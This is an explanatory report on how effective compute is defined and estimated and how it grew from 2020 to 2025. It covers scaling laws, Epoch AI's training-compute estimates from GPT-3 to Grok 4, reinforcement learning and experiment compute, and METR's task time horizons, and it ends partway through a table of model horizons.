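# Growth in effective compute from 2020 to 2025 and its relation to gains in AI task performance

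## What effective compute means and how it is calculated

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, multiplied by a factor for how well the training method uses that arithmetic. Both changed a great deal between 2020 and 2025, as developers paid for larger training runs and found methods that produced a more capable model from a run of the same size. Effective compute puts both kinds of growth in the same unit, so researchers can compare how much each did to improve AI models.

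### Training compute and scaling laws

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer spends on training a model. (Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a different quantity.)

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. During training the network predicts the next piece of a text, a computer compares the prediction with what the text really contains, and it then nudges the parameters so that the error shrinks. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token costs about six FLOP per parameter, so researchers usually estimate training compute as

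C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that reads 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Post-training is all later training, such as practice on example instructions paired with good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that was rewarded.

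A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data or its compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. L₀ is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If the developer always divides the available compute sensibly between parameters and data, the formula reduces to one in compute alone, and the removable error falls by the same proportion with every tenfold rise in C. This proportion is about 30% with the constants that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes from the 2022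 work. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes. This regularity makes effective compute possible, because if more compute reliably increases capability, researchers can express any other source of capability as the amount of compute that would have produced the same increase.

### The formula

Suppose a new training method reaches some level of capability with less compute than the old one did. The compute-equivalent gain, A, is the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one. Effective compute is then

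E = A × C

with C the training compute in FLOP. A always refers to a stated reference method, for which A equals 1 by definition, so E counts FLOP of the reference method. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation: a FLOP in 2019 bought more than a FLOP in 2012, as a dollar in one year buys more or less than a dollar in another.

If a developer's old method scores 60% on a test with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a new method gets the same score with 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then A is 3. If the developer adopts the new method and also uses five times as much compute as in the original run, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, effective compute is 3 × 1.5 × 10²⁵, or 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is fifteen times the compute of the original run.

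The two contributions multiply, and this makes ordinary percentages awkward. The budget rose by 400% and efficiency by 200%, but effective compute rose by 1,400%, not 600%. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10

Growth rates add in the same way. If all this took two years, the budget grew 2.24-fold a year and efficiency 1.73-fold, so effective compute grew 3.87-fold a year. The logarithm of 3.87 is the sum of the logarithms of 2.24 and 1.73. Doubling times combine through their reciprocals, so if the budget and efficiency each double every twelve months, effective compute doubles every six.

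A log share is one factor's part of that sum. In the example, compute has a log share of 1.61/2.71, or 59%, and the better method has the other 41%. Ho and colleagues estimate that, for language models between 2014 and 2023, better pretraining gave a gain of about 22,000-fold and physical compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplying these gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of the rise to physical compute, though the rounded factors give 58%. They call the picture stylised, which is reasonable because they never directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

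A log share measures how much of the growth in effective compute came from one source. A 59% share for compute means that compute caused 59% of the improvement in test scores only if each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount to the score, regardless of when it happens or what produces it.

Researchers call growth in A "software progress". It is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether because of better algorithms, better data or better training procedures. Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress", including the one by Ho and colleagues, who acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish algorithms that use data better from better data.

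### Where the measure came from

Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, made the first real measurement of this idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how the compute needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, had changed over time. They trained their own AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and used its score as the target. The right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They then trained well-known later networks, mostly from public code, until each reached the target. They calculated the compute by multiplying the FLOP per image, the number of images in the collection and the number of passes through it.

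Training AlexNet took 90 passes over the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, reached the same accuracy in 4 passes at 0.39 billion operations per image. With 22 times fewer passes and half the operations per image, it needed 44 times less compute, which means the compute required halved about every 16 months. Chips improving at the original Moore's law pace would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

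The factor of 44 depends heavily on how it was measured. AlexNet was within a third of a percentage point of its final score after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a factor of 30. They also made the later networks' learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) decline more smoothly, which alone often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Efficiency improved at different rates on other tasks. In English-to-French translation, a Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute.

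"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) combines its efficiency estimate with an earlier OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5 million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that increase came from using more compute and the rest from better efficiency. The paper describes this calculation as more speculative than the rest of its analysis.

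The term moved from image recognition into forecasting. Ho and colleagues trace it through a second study of computer vision in 2022 and an economic model of AI in 2023 to their own work on language models. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, lists several defects of the concept but still uses it, partly because major AI laboratories do so in their planning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written in similar terms about "compute multipliers". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, quotes his example of a twofold multiplier that cuts the cost of a model reaching 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million.

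### Savings on old capabilities and the cost of matching new ones

"Methods became three times more efficient" can mean that the new method needs a third of the compute to reach a capability the old method had already reached. It can also mean that the old method would need three times the compute to equal the best model the new method has produced.

Published definitions of the gain in effective compute differ. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. They define the gain as a function f such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old method with C. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match an improved one. They compare a model's performance with and without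 the improvement after training with compute C. They then estimate the compute C′ that would bring the unimproved model up to the improved score, and divide C′ by C.

The difference is easiest to see on a chart with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Each method has a rising line, and a more efficient method's line is further to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines at the old model's score shows how much less compute the new method needs to reach that score. The distance at the new model's score shows how much more compute the old method would need to match it. If the new line is just the old one shifted sideways, the distance is the same at every score, and both measurements give the same value of A. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, explains effective compute with this kind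 of chart, though its writer acknowledges that parallel lines are an oversimplification.

Now let the slope change. Say the removable error falls as a₁/C^γ₁ under the old method and as a₂/C^γ₂ under the new one, with the same floor L₀ for both. Setting the errors equal and solving for the old method's compute gives

A(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

where C is the compute of the model that uses the new method. When the exponents are equal the last term is 1 and A is constant. When the new method has the larger exponent, A grows with the size of the run. Take exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, and a gain of 3 for a new-method model of 10²¹ FLOP. For a model of 10²⁴ FLOP the gain is then about 12. A researcher who checks the old capability reports a threefold saving, while one who asks what it would take to match the large model reports a factor of twelve, and neither has made a mistake. (Controlled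 training runs by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that slopes really did change with the arrival of the Transformer.)

A slope change also makes the log share misleading, because A and C no longer vary independently. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and then only build larger ones until 2025, without changing the design. If the Transformer's advantage over the older design is ten times greater at the 2025 scale than at the 2018 scale, the usual calculation shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018. The log share counts this gain as software progress, even though it came entirely from larger budgets.

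Hernandez and Brown also defined effective compute by how much more compute it would have taken to scale up the methods of 2012 to reach the capabilities of 2018. But the factor of 25 they multiplied by was the reduction in compute needed to match AlexNet's performance. They thought 25 was probably too low, mainly because the first system to show a new capability may already contain large unmeasured savings. They suggested that simply enlarging DQN, an early game-playing program, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could have taken at least a thousand times as much compute.

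Others expect the opposite. *GATE* raises the possibility that progress is faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at extending the frontier. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) similarly guesses that compute savings at a fixed capability come more easily at first but reach a limit sooner. The disagreement is hard to resolve by measurement. Researchers can measure how much less compute a new method needs to reach an existing capability, because both training runs are small enough to carry out. Measuring how much compute an old method would need to match a new method's results usually requires a run too large to fund, so researchers have to extrapolate a fitted scaling law well past the data.

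### Choices that change the number

The choice of reference method matters most when slopes differ. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, with increasing compute budgets. Their efficiency gain grows by 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer in language modelling. But when the same models are measured against an ordinary Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token, the gain is a constant factor of two, so it grows by 0% a year. A claim about growth in effective compute is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference method.

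The choice of capability measure can affect A even more. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that had further training to follow instructions. They estimated the gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but found no gain on many others. A single value of A therefore depends on how those tests are weighted. Estimates based on next-token loss avoid this problem but miss some improvements. Redwood Research points out that reinforcement learning, better training objectives and better software around a model can all make it more useful without lowering its loss. Estimates based on test scores include these improvements, but they also include whatever developers achieved by tuning models to the tests.

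Estimates of A also depend on what is counted in C. Researchers infer A from a model's capability and its recorded compute, so any compute left out of C is wrongly counted as efficiency in A. If a company uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and an analyst counts only the pretraining, C will be half its true value and A will be double. This mattered little when post-training used a small share of compute. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for the improvements they surveyed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But in 2025, Redwood Research guessed that OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as GPT-4 had for pretraining.

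Reinforcement learning also complicates the calculation because it requires environments, the practice tasks in which a model can earn rewards. If a model generates the environments, Redwood Research would count the compute used to generate them as training compute. But environments that a company pays people to build by hand are neither compute nor an algorithm, so the formula has no obvious way to include them.

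Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, raises the same difficulty. Analysts usually record only the student's compute, according to the newsletter post from Epoch AI, so leaving out the teacher's large training compute makes the student look very efficient. If training the student takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP and training the teacher took 10²⁵, including the teacher multiplies the total by more than thirty. How to divide the teacher's compute among several students, or between them and the teacher's own paying users, is a matter of convention.

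Estimates usually leave out failed and exploratory runs too. Hernandez and Brown counted only the final training run of each network. An automated search through many designs produced EfficientNet, the source of their factor of 44, and the 44 excludes the compute used for that search. Leaving out these runs can also hide progress, because some improvements make training more stable over a wide range of settings, so developers waste fewer runs.

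The same hardware improvement can be counted twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example of a company that gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the company calls this repair a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts the full size of the larger cluster as compute growth, it counts the repair twice. Defining C as the FLOP that the chips actually performed during training avoids this, because the repair then raises C and leaves A unchanged. The formula still treats all FLOP as interchangeable. *GATE* objects that some of the calculations in training must run one after another, and extra chips do not speed those up.

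### When no amount of compute would be enough

Sometimes the old method cannot reach the new capability with any amount of compute. In a scaling law, this happens when the old method's error levels off above the new model's error. No value of C then solves the equation, and the gain is infinite. Gundlach and colleagues treat the function as undefined at such points. For example, making a text-only model larger does not teach it to recognise photographs, so a measure of saved compute cannot quantify the change that lets a model take images as input.

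Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to estimate the value of agent software, which lets a language model plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Bare models of any available size usually could not do such tasks, so there was no baseline for comparison. The researchers could make an estimate only from a coding test on which bare models also score some points. Hernandez and Brown noted that the factor becomes astronomical if the comparison goes back far enough that the alternative to a learning algorithm is trying every possibility in turn. In such cases, they recommended publishing the whole curve of performance against compute instead of a single number.

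A forecaster who still wants a number can switch to a later reference method, which makes the gain finite but changes what the number measures. If each doubling of compute with a new method adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase did with the old one, three doublings raise effective compute eightfold with the new method as the reference and a billionfold with the old one.

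## How much training compute grew from 2020 to 2025

Training compute is the easier half of effective compute to measure. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the language model it released in May 2020. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold between the two releases. Developers of leading models now seldom publish their training compute, so many of the available figures are outside estimates. The main public collection of these figures is Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 systems.

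### Estimating the size of a run

An analyst who knows a model's size and the amount of text it read can count the operations. To process one token, a network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, hence the six in the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens:

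6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the parameters that work on each token.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for the database, uses ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, as an example. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

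Epoch AI prefers counting operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. That guess alone adds little error, since assuming 50% utilisation instead of 30% raises the compute estimate by a factor of only 1.7. Estimates are much less accurate when the number of chips or the length of the run is also a guess.

Some developers disclose too little for either method, so Epoch AI estimates their models' compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The published figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus come from this method. Anyone studying how test scores depend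 on compute has to leave such models out, because their compute figures were themselves derived from test scores.

### The record

Epoch AI labels each estimate in the database by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, and the factor rises to 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". The table shows how the largest training runs grew, using five models as examples.

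| Model | Developer and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Size and data are public, which meets the rule for Confident |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Size and data are public, which meets the rule for Confident |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Speculative; 90% interval 0.8–4.4 × 10²⁵ |
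| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (3.5 × 10²⁶ in a later list) | Confident |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | "Significant uncertainty" |

The GPT-4 figure is based on secondhand reports about the chips OpenAI used and how long it used them. *Compute-intensive models*, a published view of the database, bases the Grok 3 figure on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on xAI's statements that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and that Grok 3 took about 15 times as much as Grok 2. The Grok 3 estimate, which is labelled Confident, therefore depends partly on the GPT-4 estimate, which is labelled Speculative.

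Epoch AI has also revised these figures. In its list of models up to September 2025, the figure for Grok 3 is about a quarter lower than before. The figure for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, up from 6.4 × 10²⁵ in an earlier list.

The Grok 4 figure depends on public statements from xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. The estimated training time is 246 million H100-hours. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would require 57% utilisation, which is above the usual range. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the run, or one of the two estimates may be slightly off.

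Errors of this size distort estimates of annual growth less over five years than over one. If Grok 4's true training compute were a third of the estimate or three times the estimate, growth since GPT-3 would be 3.4-fold or 5.2-fold a year, rather than the central estimate of 4.2-fold. Over a single year, the same error would change the growth estimate threefold, making it nearly useless.

Growth was also very uneven. In Epoch AI's list, no model released in 2024 used more compute than Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from December 2023, which used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 then used at least seven times as much.

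### The fivefold trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× a year.

Epoch AI counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* applies this rule to language models released since 2020, which gives 42 models. It estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.

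An earlier Epoch AI study, with data up to May 2024, measured growth in the training compute of the ten largest language models at each date. A single trend fitted to 2017–2024 gives growth of nearly tenfold a year. The data fit better with a trend whose slope changes around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. Growth after that point is 5.0× a year, with a 90% interval of 3.1× to 7.3×, or 6.7× a year if the trend can also jump when the slope changes. Epoch AI chose 5× as its summary figure but said the evidence was consistent with rates up to 7×.

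At 5× a year, training compute grows 3,125-fold in five years, about twice the 1,600-fold rise from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The gap is slightly wider over the actual five years and six weeks between those two releases, for which the trend gives about 3,800-fold growth.

Most of the discrepancy comes from the starting point. GPT-3 was an unusually large model for 2020. The next largest language model released that year, Google's Meena, used 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third as much, and another Google model, mT5-XXL, used 8.2 × 10²². A line fitted to the whole group passes well below GPT-3, so it shows faster growth. Compute grew 4.7× a year from Meena to Grok 4, and 6.3× a year from mT5-XXL to Grok 4. The fitted line summarizes the period better because a ratio between two models depends on which two are chosen.

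Epoch AI also checked the rate by projecting forward from GPT-3. The largest model of March 2023 should have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if compute grew 4× a year, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it grew 5× a year. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The same projection gives 4 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025. Grok 4 is near the bottom of that range, so growth since GPT-3 has been closer to 4× a year than 5×.

The largest models are often not the most capable. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas the trend of fivefold growth per year would give a factor of 56. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. An analyst who combines the capability of the best models with the compute of the largest ones will therefore overstate C and understate the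 gain from software.

### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors, using the ten largest models at each date. The number of chips per run grew 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53×, and the peak speed of each chip 1.41×. On a logarithmic scale, chip numbers account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have grown about 1.1× a year, but Epoch left it out because only 22 models had data on it.

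These three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, while training compute in the same analysis grew 4.2× a year. The figures differ because some models are missing data on one or more of the three quantities, and the missing data vary by model. Among models with all three quantities known, their product grew 4.3× a year.

Longer runs seem to have contributed less to compute growth for language models since 2020. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4× a year among 38 frontier language models. That is about 21% of fivefold annual compute growth on a log scale, with the remaining 3.6× a year coming from the number, speed and utilisation of chips. Growth from longer runs is also limited, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and algorithms. The researchers calculate that this makes runs longer than about nine months a poor choice, and they expect frontier runs to reach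 that length around 2027.

Lower numerical precision is harder to separate out. A computer can store each number with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and chips work faster on shorter numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI by Denain and Wu (2026), uses peak speeds for Nvidia's H800 of 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,513 trillion at 8 bits. The decomposition has no separate entry for precision, so a switch to shorter numbers looks like a faster chip. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust the FLOP count for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one.

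Lower numerical precision probably contributed little to the growth in frontier training compute between 2020 and 2025. Developers typically used 32-bit numbers before 2019, and Epoch AI assumes that a large company would have trained with 16-bit numbers by 2020. Most of this change therefore came before GPT-3. It may be one reason why Epoch AI measures faster growth in chip speed, at 1.6× a year, when it starts the analysis in 2017.

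By a rough calculation, more chip-hours contributed far more than better chips to the growth in training compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4. GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP would take 2.3 million chip-hours on V100s at 30% utilisation. Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours, or 105 times as many. An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 with 16-bit numbers. Together these make a factor of about 830, and the remaining factor of two comes from the unusually high utilisation (or lower precision) implied by the Grok 4 estimate.

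### Spending and price-performance

The same growth can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5× a year. If compute grows 5× a year, each dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. On a log scale, spending then accounts for 78% of the growth in compute, and compute per dollar accounts for 22%.

Direct measurements of price-performance roughly agree. Epoch AI finds that performance per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips grew 1.49× a year from 2023. It barely changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. Epoch AI uses a lower rate of 1.35× a year in its work on the length of training runs.

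The growth in cost is less certain than the growth in compute. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Their figure includes energy, staff and the cost of the share of the hardware's useful life that each run used up. At 2.4× a year, spending would explain a little over half of fivefold annual growth in compute. But the period they studied starts four years before 2020 and ends before the very expensive runs of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, about $2 per H100-hour. Fattorini and colleagues estimated that chips and staff, the two largest expenses for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, each cost tens of millions of dollars.

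### What the record leaves out

Some of the best-known models of the period have no usable estimate of training compute. Epoch AI listed 33 models from before Grok 4 that were probably trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, but gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers had disclosed too little, and estimating from test scores does not work for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they do more computation while answering. Epoch AI also named 22 models that might have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, but it had too little evidence to be sure. A trend fitted to the largest known runs will be too low if companies became more secretive as their runs became larger.

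The database also handles post-training unevenly. Epoch AI records fine-tuning, meaning further training of an already trained model, in a separate column from the main compute figure. This hardly mattered until about September 2024, when, by Epoch AI's estimate, most language models still used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. After reasoning models arrived, developers quickly scaled up reinforcement learning. xAI claimed that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3 (reported by Palazzolo in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training.

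Unrecorded reinforcement learning has a limited effect on the five-year trend. Even if it had doubled the true compute of the largest models of 2025, growth would average 5.7× a year over the five years instead of 5×. But the measured growth for the last year alone would be too low by a factor of two.

Experiments are a much larger omission. Before a company trains a model for release, its researchers test ideas in smaller runs, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget. Press reports gave $1.8 billion for running models for users, $3 billion for training, and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted research compute as $2 billion, which, with training, made about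 $5 billion for research and development.

They then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5, one of the main models, they assumed that OpenAI had used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For most other models they started from a range of training compute, such as 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o. The final runs together came to about $500 million, around a tenth of the $5 billion.

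The total is less certain than it looks, because the reports came from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. But experiments would remain the larger part even if final runs had cost three times as much. Denain and Wu later found the same pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Their share of FLOP could be higher than their share of spending, since chips are idle more often during experiments.

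The fivefold trend is meant to cover only final training runs, so leaving out experiments does not bias it. However, the trend cannot be used to measure how fast companies increased their research computing. Only scattered figures exist for that, such as Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. This 80% rise is much slower than the growth in the cost of the largest training runs, which was 3.5× a year.

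### Closed models released in 2026

No usable public estimates of training compute exist for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the parameters private. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, fourteen months after its release. If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would by then have used about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may well have trained models at that scale without announcing it, or they may have used the extra chips for other things.

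Researchers can still estimate each company's computing power, as Epoch AI does for five leading developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But these totals include experiments and serving users, and the fraction that went into any one model in 2026 is unknown.

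## How much AI task performance improved over the same years

Unlike training compute, which is measured in FLOP, task performance has no agreed unit. Researchers mostly use two scales to compare models as far apart as GPT-3 and those of late 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. For the best models, this length rose from roughly ten seconds in 2020 to about five hours at the end of 2025. Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The leading score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025.

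### Why single benchmarks run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. As models improve, their scores on it follow an S-curve. At first almost everything is too hard, so scores stay near zero, or near 25% if models can guess among four options. Scores then climb quickly before flattening out close to 100%, or somewhat lower if the answer key contains mistakes. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between strong models.

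Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's much later models, o1 and o3, would probably both score nearly 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning.

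Benchmark scores are hard to compare even while they are still rising. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that during 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%, and the best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25%. They also report that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. A comment in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread by tdo (2025), puts the best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August.

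Point gains on different tests aren't directly comparable. Scores rose 20 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on GPQA Diamond, but the GPQA score started near the top of its curve, where points are harder to gain. The steepness of the curve also depends on the test. If all the questions are about equally hard, a small improvement in the model can take the score from near zero to near 100%.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, so they cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. METR and Epoch AI each add an assumption to measure the gaps between models. METR uses human working time, and Epoch AI uses a statistical model of how scores rise.

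### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is based on the idea that AI agents (models with software that lets them run code and use other tools) often have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to complete many steps in sequence. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

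The measurement starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's first suite had 170 tasks. The second, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Software can score all of them.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the second suite that take eight hours or more.

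Next, each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit finds two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. It also determines the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, it is

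h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For GPT-5, METR first reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A β of about 0.8 fits both, and the resulting curve gives GPT-5 a predicted success rate of about 86% on 15-minute tasks and about 26% on eight-hour tasks.

A model may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

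### From seconds to hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the larger suite. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes for six of them, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
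| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

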